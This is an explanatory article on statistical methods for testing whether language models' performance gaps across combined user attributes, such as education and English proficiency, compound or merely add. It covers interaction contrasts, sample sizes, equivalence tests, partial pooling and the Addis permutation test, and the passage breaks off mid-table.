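The same description in a prompt can refer to the user asking the question, a third person the model has to judge, or a character the model has to play. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' refusal rates came from models playing a character. Rahul and colleagues asked models to judge a third person. Each prompt described an invented Indian person in an everyday scene, and the model rated statements such as "This person is the life of the party."

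Only a profile of the user can directly test whether a model serves some users worse. A model could answer a poor Dalit user's tax questions perfectly and still rate a poor Dalit stranger as unusually anxious. Such ratings matter a great deal if an employer uses the model to screen applicants, but they are weak evidence of how well it would answer the applicants' own questions.

### Cues that overlap

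One piece of text in an invented profile can suggest several attributes. A first name hints at race and social class. Dialect changes grammar and formality as well as the writer's apparent background. A biography may add a hobby, a job and a home town.

Extra details in a profile can distort the gap for one attribute without producing a false excess. If every less educated user in the test is also a farmhand, and mentioning farm work lowers accuracy by 3 points, the measured education gap will be 3 points too large. But the interaction contrast won't change as long as the drop is the same for native and non-native speakers. A false excess can arise when a detail appears in only one cell, or when two cues suggest the same thing.

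Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong for users it takes to be American and 16% for users it takes to be foreign, and nothing else matters. An evaluator crosses two cues, a foreign birthplace and broken English, without stating a birthplace for the other users. Broken English already implies a foreign origin, so adding the birthplace changes nothing. With subtler cues, say an unusual name and a few unidiomatic phrases, each alone might rarely lead the model to treat the user as foreign, while the two together often do:

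| Cues in the profile | Strong cues: treated as foreign | Error rate | Subtle cues: treated as foreign | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Origin only | 100% | 16% | 10% | 10.6% |
| English only | 100% | 16% | 10% | 10.6% |
| Both | 100% | 16% | 60% | 13.6% |
| **Excess, in points** | | **−6** | | **+2.4** |

The strong cues make the two disadvantages look as if they overlap, and the subtle ones make them look as if they compound. In both cases the model penalises only one thing. If h is the penalty and q is the share of conversations in which the model treats the user as foreign, the false excess is

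h × (q11 − q10 − q01 + q00)

Subtle cues are common. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess the race of users whose prompts contained cues associated with Black Americans. Llama 3.1 8B guessed "Black" for 99.4% of prompts that stated that the user was Black, 14.5% of those in African American Vernacular English, and 5% to 11% of those with a typically Black name. When the first cue is subtle, a second hint could therefore often change the model's guess.

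A cue can also change a model's answers without the model guessing anything about the user. OLMo 2, another small model, never inferred that the writers of the dialect prompts were Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models tested. It may have been reacting only to unfamiliar grammar.

### Contradictions and caricatures

Crossing every attribute with every other produces some implausible personas. Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently, so their 10,000 personas include men described as lesbian. They kept these personas because they needed every combination, but warn that an interaction found there may only reflect how a model reacts to a contradiction. They restricted each persona's religion to those in which its caste occurs. This left most combinations of caste and religion empty, so they could not test the two together.

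The question can contradict the profile. One salary question that Neplenbroek and colleagues used mentions the user's "B.A. in Communications." If an evaluator put a profile of someone who left school at 14 before this question, the prompts for less educated users would contain a contradiction that the others lack. Adding a foreign birthplace might make the contradiction easier to explain away, which would itself create an interaction between education and birthplace.

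By contrast, the people in profiles written by language models are too typical. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, cite a comparison in which model-written personas used far more racial markers and culturally coded language than human-written ones. Exaggerated cues can hide compounding. If one cue already pushes the error rate close to its ceiling, a second cannot add much, and the disparities will seem to overlap even if milder, more realistic cues would add or compound.

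### Stated and implied attributes

Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models. For each method, they ran 24 comparisons on tasks such as giving medical advice and judging who was at fault in a personal dispute. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 comparisons when the user stated the attribute, 9 when the model was given a real person's earlier conversation, and 1 when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a name. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) also finds that students' names changed automated feedback on their essays less, and less consistently, than stated attributes did.

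The direction can change too. In Weeber and colleagues' dispute task, conversation histories tended to give Black users higher accuracy and white users lower accuracy, while stating the user's race reversed the pattern. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice, using names, dialect, conversation histories and stated labels. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite answers about which race fared better. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. (The majority isn't necessarily right, and many of the gaps were small.)

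Neither study tests for compounding. But an interaction contrast combines four error rates, and if the choice of cue can reverse a gap between two of them, it can surely reverse the contrast too.

Stated attributes are the easiest to control, but they may give the model information it would seldom get from a real user. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to guess people's attributes from a single real conversation. It did no better than random guessing on education, but on English proficiency it scored 70 out of 100, compared with 59 for always guessing the most common level. A profile that states both attributes therefore makes them equally available to the model, which they aren't in ordinary conversations. Such a profile is a more realistic test of a chatbot that stores facts about its users, or of people who choose to mention their schooling.

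### How implied cues combine

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied pairs of implied cues in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write conversations in which a user never states an identity but hints at one, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa or using teenage slang. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters replied, and the researchers compared these lists with those from matched conversations without hints.

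The conversations with two identities contained four hints, two for each. For comparison, the researchers made versions with only one identity by replacing the other identity's two hints with neutral remarks, which kept the number of hints about the remaining identity the same. Otherwise, a conversation with two hints about race and two about gender might differ from one with four hints about race simply because it contains fewer hints about race.

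Yan and colleagues' main behavioural finding is that two cues together change the recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each makes alone. But they measured change as the distance in meaning between the plots of the recommended films, and these distances may not add up even when the cues' effects do. If any change of wording moves the list by 0.2 and each identity cue moves it by a further 0.1, one cue gives a distance of 0.3 and two give 0.4. That is 33% less than 0.6, the sum of the two single-cue distances. Yan and colleagues compare single cues with a baseline for ordinary variation, but their additive prediction sums the two distances without subtracting that baseline.

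The paper's two negative controls use a more informative measure, the share of recommended films associated with an identity. In one control, cueing two identities did not produce unusually many films associated with both. In 86 of 130 cells, such films were rarer than expected if the two associations were independent.

The other control is the interaction contrast itself, calculated from conversations with both cues, each cue alone and neither. For the first identity in each pair, none of the 90 contrasts was significant and their average was almost exactly zero. For the second identity, 3 of 90 were significant, all in one model. On this measure, the effects of the two cues roughly add. This isn't very surprising, since there is no obvious reason why a hint about gender would change the number of films about Black culture. With 50 conversations per condition, the test could also miss modest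 interactions.

The researchers also compared identities with each other instead of with neutral conversations, and 12 of 405 contrasts were significant. In Llama 3 8B, hints that the user was Black rather than white raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 when they suggested a man. These findings are compatible with the near-zero results because each contrast between identities combines four of the comparisons with neutral conversations, so departures too small to detect individually can add up to a detectable one. The five-film limit may also explain part of the pattern, because a film associated with race can take the place of one associated with gender.

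The two cues remained partly separate inside the models. Yan and colleagues recorded how each cue changed the models' activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its answer. A weighted sum of the changes from each cue alone reproduced much of the change from both cues together, but left roughly 30% to 42% of its size unexplained. They then tried to remove one cue's influence by subtracting its average direction from the activations. In Mistral 7B, removing gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 points and barely changed the share associated with race, but they had to subtract five times the amount that would exactly cancel the direction. In Qwen3 8B, removing race also lowered the share of age-associated films, so race and age were hard to separate in at least that model.

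Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their cues introduce topics as well as signal identities. Someone who has just talked about Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because of the topic, not because of any inference about the speaker. The neutral conversations don't rule this out.

### Better profiles

A minimal pair changes only one thing in the text, for example "I left school at 16" and "I left university at 22." Every profile should state a level of both attributes, even when that level is the advantaged one, because a model may assume a level that isn't stated. Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed "White" for nearly all prompts without a cue, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that it didn't know.

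Even a minimal pair differs in more than the attribute it names. "I grew up speaking Korean" suggests a country as well as a language, so the evaluator should rotate through many languages and phrasings. Asking more questions with the same four profiles won't remove the effects of their particular wording. Rahul and colleagues used 50 scenes, with one sentence per attribute and most of the sentences in random order. When they reworded every prompt, one of their results, that models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people, weakened or disappeared in most models.

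Full crossing, which tests every combination of attributes, can separate the effects of cues that usually occur together. To separate the effect of broken English from that of foreign origin, the evaluator can state a birthplace in every profile and pair each birthplace with both standard and broken English. A few of these profiles will be unusual, such as an American-born user who writes broken English, but without them the evaluator can't tell which cue matters.

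Rahul and colleagues' counterfactual quartets are the tightest version of the design. They take a finished persona and make four versions that differ only in two labels, keeping the scene and all other attributes the same. Anything that shifts all four answers equally then cancels out of the contrast:

(s + a + b + i) − (s + a) − (s + b) + s = i

Here, s is the answer for the unchanged persona, a and b are the effects of the two labels, and i is their interaction. Quartets can also test combinations that are too rare in a random sample. For comparison, the researchers included two small changes they didn't expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. The result was small but not zero, which gives some idea of how large a contrast must be to deserve attention.

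A quartet shows that two labels caused an interaction, but not that the model interprets the labels as the evaluator intended. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the cues before drawing conclusions. For a test of compounding, the evaluator could ask the model to guess both attributes for each of the four profiles. If the sentence about schooling also changes the guesses about English, the cues overlap. Passing this check doesn't prove that a cue is clean, as OLMo 2's reaction to dialect shows. Tonneau and colleagues also advise using several kinds of cue and reporting each result and the range, instead of one pooled figure.

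### Checks against real users

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini to put nine questions to their own accounts. The chatbots' answers varied more than in ordinary tests without a user's history. Synthetic profiles came closer to reproducing this variety, but they could match it and still misrepresent the gaps between groups.

Models that play the user through a whole conversation seem less reliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points, depending on which model played the user. Simulation was least accurate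 for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

That unevenness is a particular problem for a test of compounding. If simulation lowers every group's error rate by 2 points, the interaction contrast stays the same. But if it lowers the rate by 8 points for less educated non-native speakers and by 2 points for everyone else, the contrast understates the excess by 6 points. A check against real users therefore needs enough people in all four groups, and a general sample of volunteers may include very few with both little schooling and limited English.

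## How much data does a test for compounding need?

An evaluator can only estimate the four error rates in the interaction contrast. Each estimate has sampling error, and the contrast combines the sampling errors of all four.

In the simplest design, the evaluator asks the model n questions under each profile, with different questions for each, and takes one answer per question. Each question and answer is one trial. The variance of an estimated error rate, which measures how far chance spreads it, is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of independent estimates add, even when the contrast subtracts one estimate from another:

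variance of the contrast = [p11(1 − p11) + p10(1 − p10) + p01(1 − p01) + p00(1 − p00)]/n

If all four rates are near 10%, each term in the bracket is about 0.09 and the variance is about 0.36/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. With 1,000 trials per cell, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the estimate. That is almost as large as the 4-point penalty for non-native speakers in the invented table.

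The number of trials per cell follows from the size of the effect that the evaluator wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

Here δ is that effect, and V, which is 0.36 for the contrast, is n times the variance of the estimate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting an effect of size δ.

| Effect to detect, with error rates near 10% | V | Trials per cell |
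|---|---|---|
| 2-point gap for one attribute, averaged over both levels of the other | 0.09 | 1,760 |
| 2-point gap for one attribute, measured from the reference group | 0.18 | 3,530 |
| 2-point interaction | 0.36 | 7,060 |
| 1-point interaction | 0.36 | 28,200 |

Noise increases with the error rate until it peaks at 50%. In the invented table with 22% in the last cell, detecting the 2-point excess takes about 10,100 trials per cell, or about 40,000 answers in all. If the last cell is 25% instead, the excess is 5 points and detecting it takes only about 1,700 trials per cell.

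### Four times the data, or sixteen

The statistician Andrew Gelman made the best-known version of this argument in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over both levels of the other. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so an interaction of the same size needs four times the sample. Halving the size of the interaction multiplies the required sample by four again, to sixteen times the original.

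The first factor of four follows from algebra, but the second is a guess about how large interactions are relative to main effects. In a 2023 post explaining the rule, Gelman gives the example of a treatment with an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another. The main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, a ratio he thinks is a reasonable default for psychology and medicine. If the effects were 30 and 10, the interaction would equal the main effect, and four times the sample would be enough. If they were 40 and 0, the interaction would be twice the main effect and no harder to detect. The 2017 version of Face++ was close to this last case.

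The multiples also depend on what counts as the effect of one attribute. Each disparity in the four-cell decomposition is measured from the reference group, so it uses only two of the four cells. Detecting an interaction takes twice the sample needed to detect such a disparity if the two are equally large, and eight times if the interaction is half as large. In a simulation with 1,000 data points in Gelman's first post, the standard error was 0.63 for an average effect, 0.89 for an effect within the baseline group and 1.26 for the interaction.

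An audit sized to detect the effects of single attributes will therefore usually be too small to test their combination. If it has 80% power for a main effect, it has about 29% power for an interaction of the same size and 10% for an interaction half that size. In the 10% case, the few estimates that reach significance also exaggerate the effect, averaging more than three times its true size in Gelman's simulation.

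Some epidemiologists respond by accepting a 20% risk of a false finding when they test interactions. Marshall (2007), in *Power for tests of interaction*, found that this usefully improved power in only 7 of 27 scenarios across three study sizes. In most of the others, power was either already high or still too low. In one scenario, each of two exposures tripled the odds of disease, and both together multiplied them by 12 instead of the 9 expected if their effects multiplied. A study with 300 patients and 600 healthy people had a 14% chance of detecting this difference, and accepting the 20% risk raised that chance only to 35%.

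### Rare refusals

Ratios become unstable when refusals are rare. The variance of the logarithm of the risk-ratio measure is approximately the sum of (1 − p)/(np) over the four cells, where n is the number of questions in a cell and p is its refusal rate. This variance depends mostly on the number of refusals, np, and hardly at all on how many questions the model answered.

Suppose refusal rates are near 3% and each cell has 1,000 trials, which gives about 30 refusals per cell. The standard error of the log ratio is then about 0.36. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 1.01, and converting back from logarithms gives a ratio measure of about 2.7, the smallest interaction the test can reliably detect. If the model refused the other three groups 3% of the time, it would have to refuse the doubly disadvantaged group about 8% of the time for the test to reliably detect the interaction. To detect a ratio measure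 of 1.5, the evaluator would need roughly 6,200 trials per cell.

### The same questions under every profile

Asking every question under all four profiles usually reduces the number of questions needed. For each question, the evaluator scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, and calculates

d = e11 − e10 − e01 + e00

where each e is the score under one profile. The average of d over N questions is the interaction contrast, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √N. The sum of p(1 − p)/n no longer applies, because it assumes that the four rates are independent.

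Pairing helps because the difficulty of the question cancels out, as the shared scene does in a counterfactual quartet. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models, where it reduces the variance whenever the same questions tend to be hard for both. Results from one model under two profiles should match even more often than results from two different models, but how much more often has to be checked in the data.

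*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used many pairs of models to estimate how much pairing and averaging help. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

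A small pilot can estimate the standard deviation of d. Its square is V, which the sample-size formula uses to give the number of questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a similar calculation for comparisons between two models. At the recommended number of questions, actual power was between 79.6% and 82.7%, against a target of 80%. But a pilot's estimates can be off by chance, and those errors carry over into the recommended number.

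### Questions, answers and wordings

Even with pairing, a test's results have three sources of random variation, which need different remedies. The true contrast differs from question to question, the model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs, and each profile could have been worded differently.

For one fixed wording of the four profiles, Miller's sample-size formula extends to the interaction contrast:

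number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (Q + A/K)/δ²

Q is the variance of the true contrast between questions, A is the random variation in the answers, added over the four profiles, and K is the number of answers per question and profile. Suppose A is 0.20 and Q is 0.02, and the evaluator wants to detect a 2-point interaction:

| Answers per question and profile | Questions needed | Total answers |
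|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,320 | 17,300 |
| 4 | 1,370 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 780 | 31,400 |
| 100 | 430 | 173,000 |

Collecting repeated answers to each question at first reduces the number of questions the test needs, but further repeats soon make almost no difference, and the test still needs about 390 questions however many repeats the evaluator collects. If new questions take no effort to obtain, asking each question once requires the fewest answers in total in this case. But good questions are often scarce, and Wang found that in paired comparisons random variation in answers usually exceeds variation between questions, so a few repeats are often worthwhile.

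Lowering the model's sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. It changes which answers the model gives. It can also turn variation among answers to the same question, which averaging would remove, into differences between questions that remain after averaging. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that remains however many times each question is sampled.

A rephrased or translated question isn't fully new either. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Miller found that one model's standard error was 1.88 times as large once he treated the versions of each problem as a cluster, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with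 all its paraphrases when it estimates uncertainty. With real users, each person is also a cluster, so one person's four tasks don't count as four independent trials.

The wording of the profiles matters when the claim is about a group of users. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides each source of variation by the number of times the evaluator has sampled it. For an interaction contrast, with N questions, M sets of profile wordings and K answers to each combination, this becomes

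variance = W/M + Q/N + R/(N × M) + A/(N × M × K)

W is the variance between wordings, and R covers how the effect of wording varies between questions. Only adding wordings (a larger M) reduces the first term. If the contrast varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with one wording has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million questions. Detecting a 2-point interaction with 80% power would then take at least eight wordings.

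An evaluator who leaves out such terms gets confidence intervals that shrink towards the wrong value. In Messing's tests of safety ratings and political labels, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety test, most of the missing variation came from the choice of AI judge, and little came from the wording of the prompt. Prompt wording also made little difference on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. But Messing varied the wording of instructions. The wording of user profiles may well matter more, because different cues for the same attribute often led to opposite conclusions.

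Weeber and colleagues collected more than 10.5 million responses, but each persona had only five names or five earlier conversations. For a claim about how models treat people whose names suggest a given group, the relevant sample is five names, and collecting more responses to the same names doesn't make it larger.

How much of this variation to count depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. An estimate of the first has to account only for random variation in the answers, while an estimate of the second also has to account for variation between questions. Tasks with the same average accuracy can differ in both kinds of variation.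 According to NIST's summary of the report, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one task their results were more consistent for each question and varied more between questions. A claim about less educated non-native speakers also has to account for the many ways such people might present themselves, not just one description of them.

### When a test finds nothing

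If error rates are near 10% and the true excess is 2 points, a test with 1,000 independent trials per cell has only an 18% chance of detecting it. The evaluator should therefore expect a null result whether or not the disparities compound. For example, the main test in Rahul and colleagues' audit had too little data to detect an interaction between caste and class, which they then found in 12 of 13 models using counterfactual quartets.

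With real users, the smallest group usually limits how precisely an evaluator can measure the interaction. Suppose there are 10,000 people in each of three groups but only 100 less educated non-native speakers, with one question per person. At error rates near 10%, the standard error of the interaction is 3.0 points, and 97% of the variance comes from the smallest group. Even if the other three groups' error rates were known exactly, detecting a 2-point interaction would take about 1,760 people in the smallest group.

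To show that disparities add, an evaluator has to rule out departures from additivity that are large enough to matter. An equivalence test does this with bounds chosen before anyone sees the data, such as an excess between −2 and +2 points. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds, the evaluator can conclude that any interaction is smaller than 2 points. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each bound, each with a 5% risk of error. An interval from −1 to +1 would pass and one from −3 to +3 would fail, though both results would be non-significant in an ordinary test.

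Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. With error rates near 10% and no true interaction, 80% power requires about 7,700 independent trials per cell for bounds of 2 points and about 30,800 for bounds of 1 point. An evaluator who only wants to rule out compounding can test the upper bound alone, which requires about 5,600 trials per cell for a 2-point bound. The result applies only to the chosen scale. Bounds of 2 points might be strict enough for error rates near 20%, but they would be very lenient for refusal rates near 3%, where an excess of just under 2 points could still be most of the usual rate.

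Deciding what to assume until the data show otherwise is partly a moral choice. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an "optimist" who presumes that a system performs well enough for every group and a "pessimist" who presumes that it doesn't. Suppose the required accuracy is 70% and the test includes 100 people from a group. The optimist condemns the system only if it is right for 62 or fewer, while the pessimist approves it only if it is right for 77 or more. If it is right for 63 to 76, the verdict depends on the presumption. The paper tests whether each group meets a minimum standard, not whether there is an interaction, but an equivalence test puts the burden of proof in the same place as the pessimist does. It also gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups, since they can't pass without it.

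### Borrowing strength from other groups

Small cells become more common as evaluators add attributes. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from US census data. The smaller gender group had 9,216 people, but the smallest group defined by gender, nationality and race had five.

An error rate based on five people is very noisy, but an additive prediction based on everyone else could be wrong for them. Partial pooling combines the two. Foulds and colleagues start with a logistic regression that adds the effects of the separate attributes. They then assume that each group's true log-odds follow a normal distribution around this prediction, and they estimate its spread from the data. The estimate for a small group stays close to the prediction unless the group's results are extreme, while the estimate for a large group can move far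 from it.

The calculation is easiest to follow in percentage points. If T is the variance of true departures from addition and S is the chance variance of one group's rate, then

estimated departure = observed departure × T/(T + S)

Suppose addition predicts an error rate of 20%, the observed rate is 25%, and true departures from addition have a standard deviation of 2 points. For a group of 50 people, S is 0.20 × 0.80/50 = 0.0032, and the 5-point departure shrinks to about 0.6 points. For a group of 5,000, it shrinks only to about 4.6 points.

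Foulds and colleagues compared how well several models predicted who had a high income. With a tenth of the census training data, partial pooling predicted outcomes better than the raw rates, but a Bayesian logistic regression without interactions did slightly better than partial pooling. The extra flexibility to model interactions helped little there, perhaps because income in that dataset roughly followed the additive pattern in log-odds.

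Health researchers use a similar method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats people as members of intersectional groups, much as education researchers treat pupils as members of schools. The analyst first fits a model that includes only the groups, to estimate how much of the variation in the outcome lies between groups rather than within them. A second model adds the separate effects of gender, education and the other attributes. If those effects are additive, they explain all the differences between groups. Any remaining variation between groups indicates interaction, and the model gives a partially pooled estimate of how far each group departs from the additive prediction.

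Both methods assume that one bell curve can describe all the departures from addition. This is risky when one rare group suffers a severe interaction and the others have none, because the model will pull that group's estimate towards zero. Both methods also need many cells. A four-cell table leaves only one departure after the analyst has fitted the baseline and the two separate effects. The analyst can't estimate from one departure how widely departures usually vary, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. For yes-or-no outcomes, the models usually work in log-odds, and a departure of zero on that scale can still mean an excess in percentage points. Pooling can also still produce many false findings, as MAIHDA did in Rahul and colleagues' synthetic tests.

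### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Another approach is to use a different test for small groups, without pooling their estimates. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's rate of favourable decisions with the rate for everyone else. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, it uses an ordinary test based on the bell curve. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which initially treats all rates as equally likely, updates that assumption with the counts, and simulates thousands of plausible values for the gap. With refusals near 3%, a group would need about 1,000 trials to qualify for the ordinary test.

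They also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If 30% of people get an unfavourable decision, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least six members get one. If 90% of people get one, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member gets one. An evaluator can run this calculation before collecting data to avoid presenting an inevitable null result as evidence that a group isn't disadvantaged.

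This test checks for a difference between a group and everyone else, so disparities that only add can easily produce a positive result. To test for compounding, an evaluator could simulate plausible values for each of the four rates, calculate the interaction contrast for each simulated set, and check whether zero falls within the middle 95% of the results.

The flat starting assumption needs care when outcomes are rare. It treats refusal rates of 90% and 3% as equally likely, which has little effect on the estimate with thousands of trials but a large effect with 20. Even if the model refuses none of 20 questions from the doubly disadvantaged group, the calculation gives an average refusal rate of 4.5%. If the other three cells had precisely measured rates of 3%, the estimated excess for this group would be 1.5 points.

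## Which audit methods can tell compounding from addition?

With two attributes and one outcome, an evaluator needs only the interaction contrast and its confidence interval. Some audits of language models are much larger. Rahul and colleagues gave each of their invented people six attributes and asked models 82 questions about each person. They could test 738 pairs of attribute values, such as "woman" and "Muslim", and had a profile of answers for each pair instead of one error rate. Evaluators can search so many combinations in several ways, but those who use one common method mistake addition for interaction.

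### Worse than either attribute alone

Under the single-attribute criterion, a combination counts as intersectional when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Less educated non-native speakers in the original invented table meet this criterion, even though their excess is zero.

When the answers cover several traits, auditors measure how far each group lies from a reference point. Rahul and colleagues give an example in which a model rates people on anxiety and depression, with Hindu men as the reference. Being a woman adds 3 points of anxiety, and being Muslim adds 4 points of depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman gets both increases, which by Pythagoras's theorem puts her √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. Either attribute alone would put her only 3 or 4 points away, so the criterion indicates intersectional bias even though the attributes don't interact.

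They also prove when this happens. Let u and v be the shifts that two attributes cause in a model's answers, with u at least as long as v. If the effects add, the combination shifts the answers by u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2u·v

The dot product u·v is positive if the shifts point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. The criterion therefore flags purely additive effects unless the two shifts strongly oppose each other. If the shifts are equal in length, it flags them whenever they are less than 120 degrees apart.

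The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose one attribute raises the error rate from 10% to 16% and another lowers it from 10% to 6%. Adding the two effects predicts a rate of 12% for users with both attributes. If their actual rate is 15%, the excess is 3 points, but the criterion misses it because 15% is below 16%.

With several traits, the direction of the interaction also matters. In the example of the Muslim woman, an interaction of 1.5 points increases her distance from 5 to 6.5 if it pushes her further along the same line, but only to about 5.2 if it pushes her at a right angle to that line. In the right-angle case, the combination changes the answers in a way that neither attribute does alone, and Rahul and colleagues say this is the case intersectionality theory is about.

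### Why shuffling the labels tests the wrong thing

Auditors usually combine the criterion with a significance test. In a permutation test, they shuffle the identity labels, so each person keeps their answers but gets someone else's identity. They repeat this many times and check whether the real result is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled results.

Shuffling removes every link between identity and answers, including the separate effects of the attributes. The original invented table shows why this is a problem. If its four cells are of equal size, the average error rate is 15% overall, 18% for less educated users, 17% for non-native speakers and 20% for users who are both. The error rate for users who are both is therefore 2 points further from the overall average than the rate for less educated users, the worse of the two single-attribute groups. In shuffled data, every group's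 error rate is close to 15%, so this 2-point difference disappears. With enough questions, the difference will therefore be highly significant in the test, although the excess over the sum of the two separate effects is exactly zero.

The test correctly rejected the hypothesis that identity makes no difference. But a claim of compounding needs evidence against the hypothesis that each attribute has its own effect and these effects add. Rahul and colleagues find the same flaw in audits that use t-tests, rank tests or comparisons with a prompt that mentions no identity.

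### How Addis works

Rahul and colleagues developed a test with the right null hypothesis and called it Addis, short for Additive Intersectional Screen. It has five steps:

1. Fit a linear regression to everyone's answers, with a separate coefficient for each value of each attribute and no interaction terms.
2. For each combination, average the differences between the actual answers and the regression's predictions. The length of this average is the combination's distance from addition.
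3. Create 2,000 artificial datasets that keep the separate effects but contain no interaction, and repeat the first two steps on each.
4. Standardise each distance by subtracting that combination's typical distance and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the smallest groups, which are the noisiest, would dominate the results.
5. Record the largest of the 738 standardised distances in each artificial dataset. Flag a real combination only if its own exceeds 95% of these maxima.

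The regression includes all six attributes because the people in one cell may differ from others in more than the two attributes being tested. If a cell contained many poor people, leaving social class out of the regression would make the effect of poverty look like an interaction between those two attributes.

The third step uses a method by statisticians David Freedman and David Lane. For each person, it keeps the predicted answers, randomly flips the sign of the leftover part (the actual answers minus the predicted ones), and adds the two back together. If a combination really interacts, the leftovers of its members tend to point the same way. After the flips, about half point each way, so they cancel out.

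This works if people's leftovers are independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative. Error rates break the second condition, because at a rate of 10% the leftover is −0.1 for every right answer and +0.9 for every wrong one. This matters little in large groups, where the average follows a bell curve, but an evaluator who applied Addis to rare refusals in small groups would need to check the asymmetry. Shared wording can break the first condition. In one model, the chance of a false finding rose to as much as 23.5% when the regression left out the effects of the 50 scenes, and was near 5% when it included them.

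The regression's residuals can also understate the excess in a cell. In the version of the invented table with 25% in the last cell, the regression predicts 23.75% for less educated non-native speakers. The residual is 1.25 points, a quarter of the 5-point excess, because the regression spreads the excess over the table. The other three residuals are just as large, so they can't show which cell is unusual. Singling out the last cell depends on the choice of reference group.

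With more than two levels per attribute, an unusual cell stands out, but it also shifts the residuals of other cells. In a table of three gender identities and four sexual orientations, with equal numbers in every cell, raising one cell by 6 points gives it a residual of 3 points. The other cells with the same gender identity have residuals of −1, and those with the same orientation have −1.5. Because one real interaction can cause several combinations to be flagged, Rahul and colleagues add the strongest combination to the regression and test the others again as a diagnostic.

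A distance has no sign, so Addis also flags combinations that fare better than addition predicts. To claim compounding, an evaluator must check the direction of the residual and whether the outcome is a harm.

### Hundreds of tests at once

If an evaluator tested 738 combinations at the usual 5% level and nothing interacted, about 37 would look significant by chance. Even ten yes-or-no attributes form 45 pairs. If the 45 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding, called the family-wise error rate, is 90%.

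The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 738 combinations, each would need a p-value below about 0.007%. The last step of Addis gives similar protection but also accounts for the overlap between combinations. "Woman and Muslim" and "woman and poor" have many people in common, so their results tend to rise and fall together. The artificial data reproduce this pattern.

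Some evaluators instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. This is reasonable for a first search if a second test will check its findings.

### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows which combinations truly interact in a real model's answers. Rahul and colleagues therefore made test data from the answers of three small models, keeping each attribute's separate effect and removing all interactions. Every flag in these 150 datasets is a false one. They then planted interactions of known size in copies of the data and counted how many each method found:

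| Measure | Data for comparison | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
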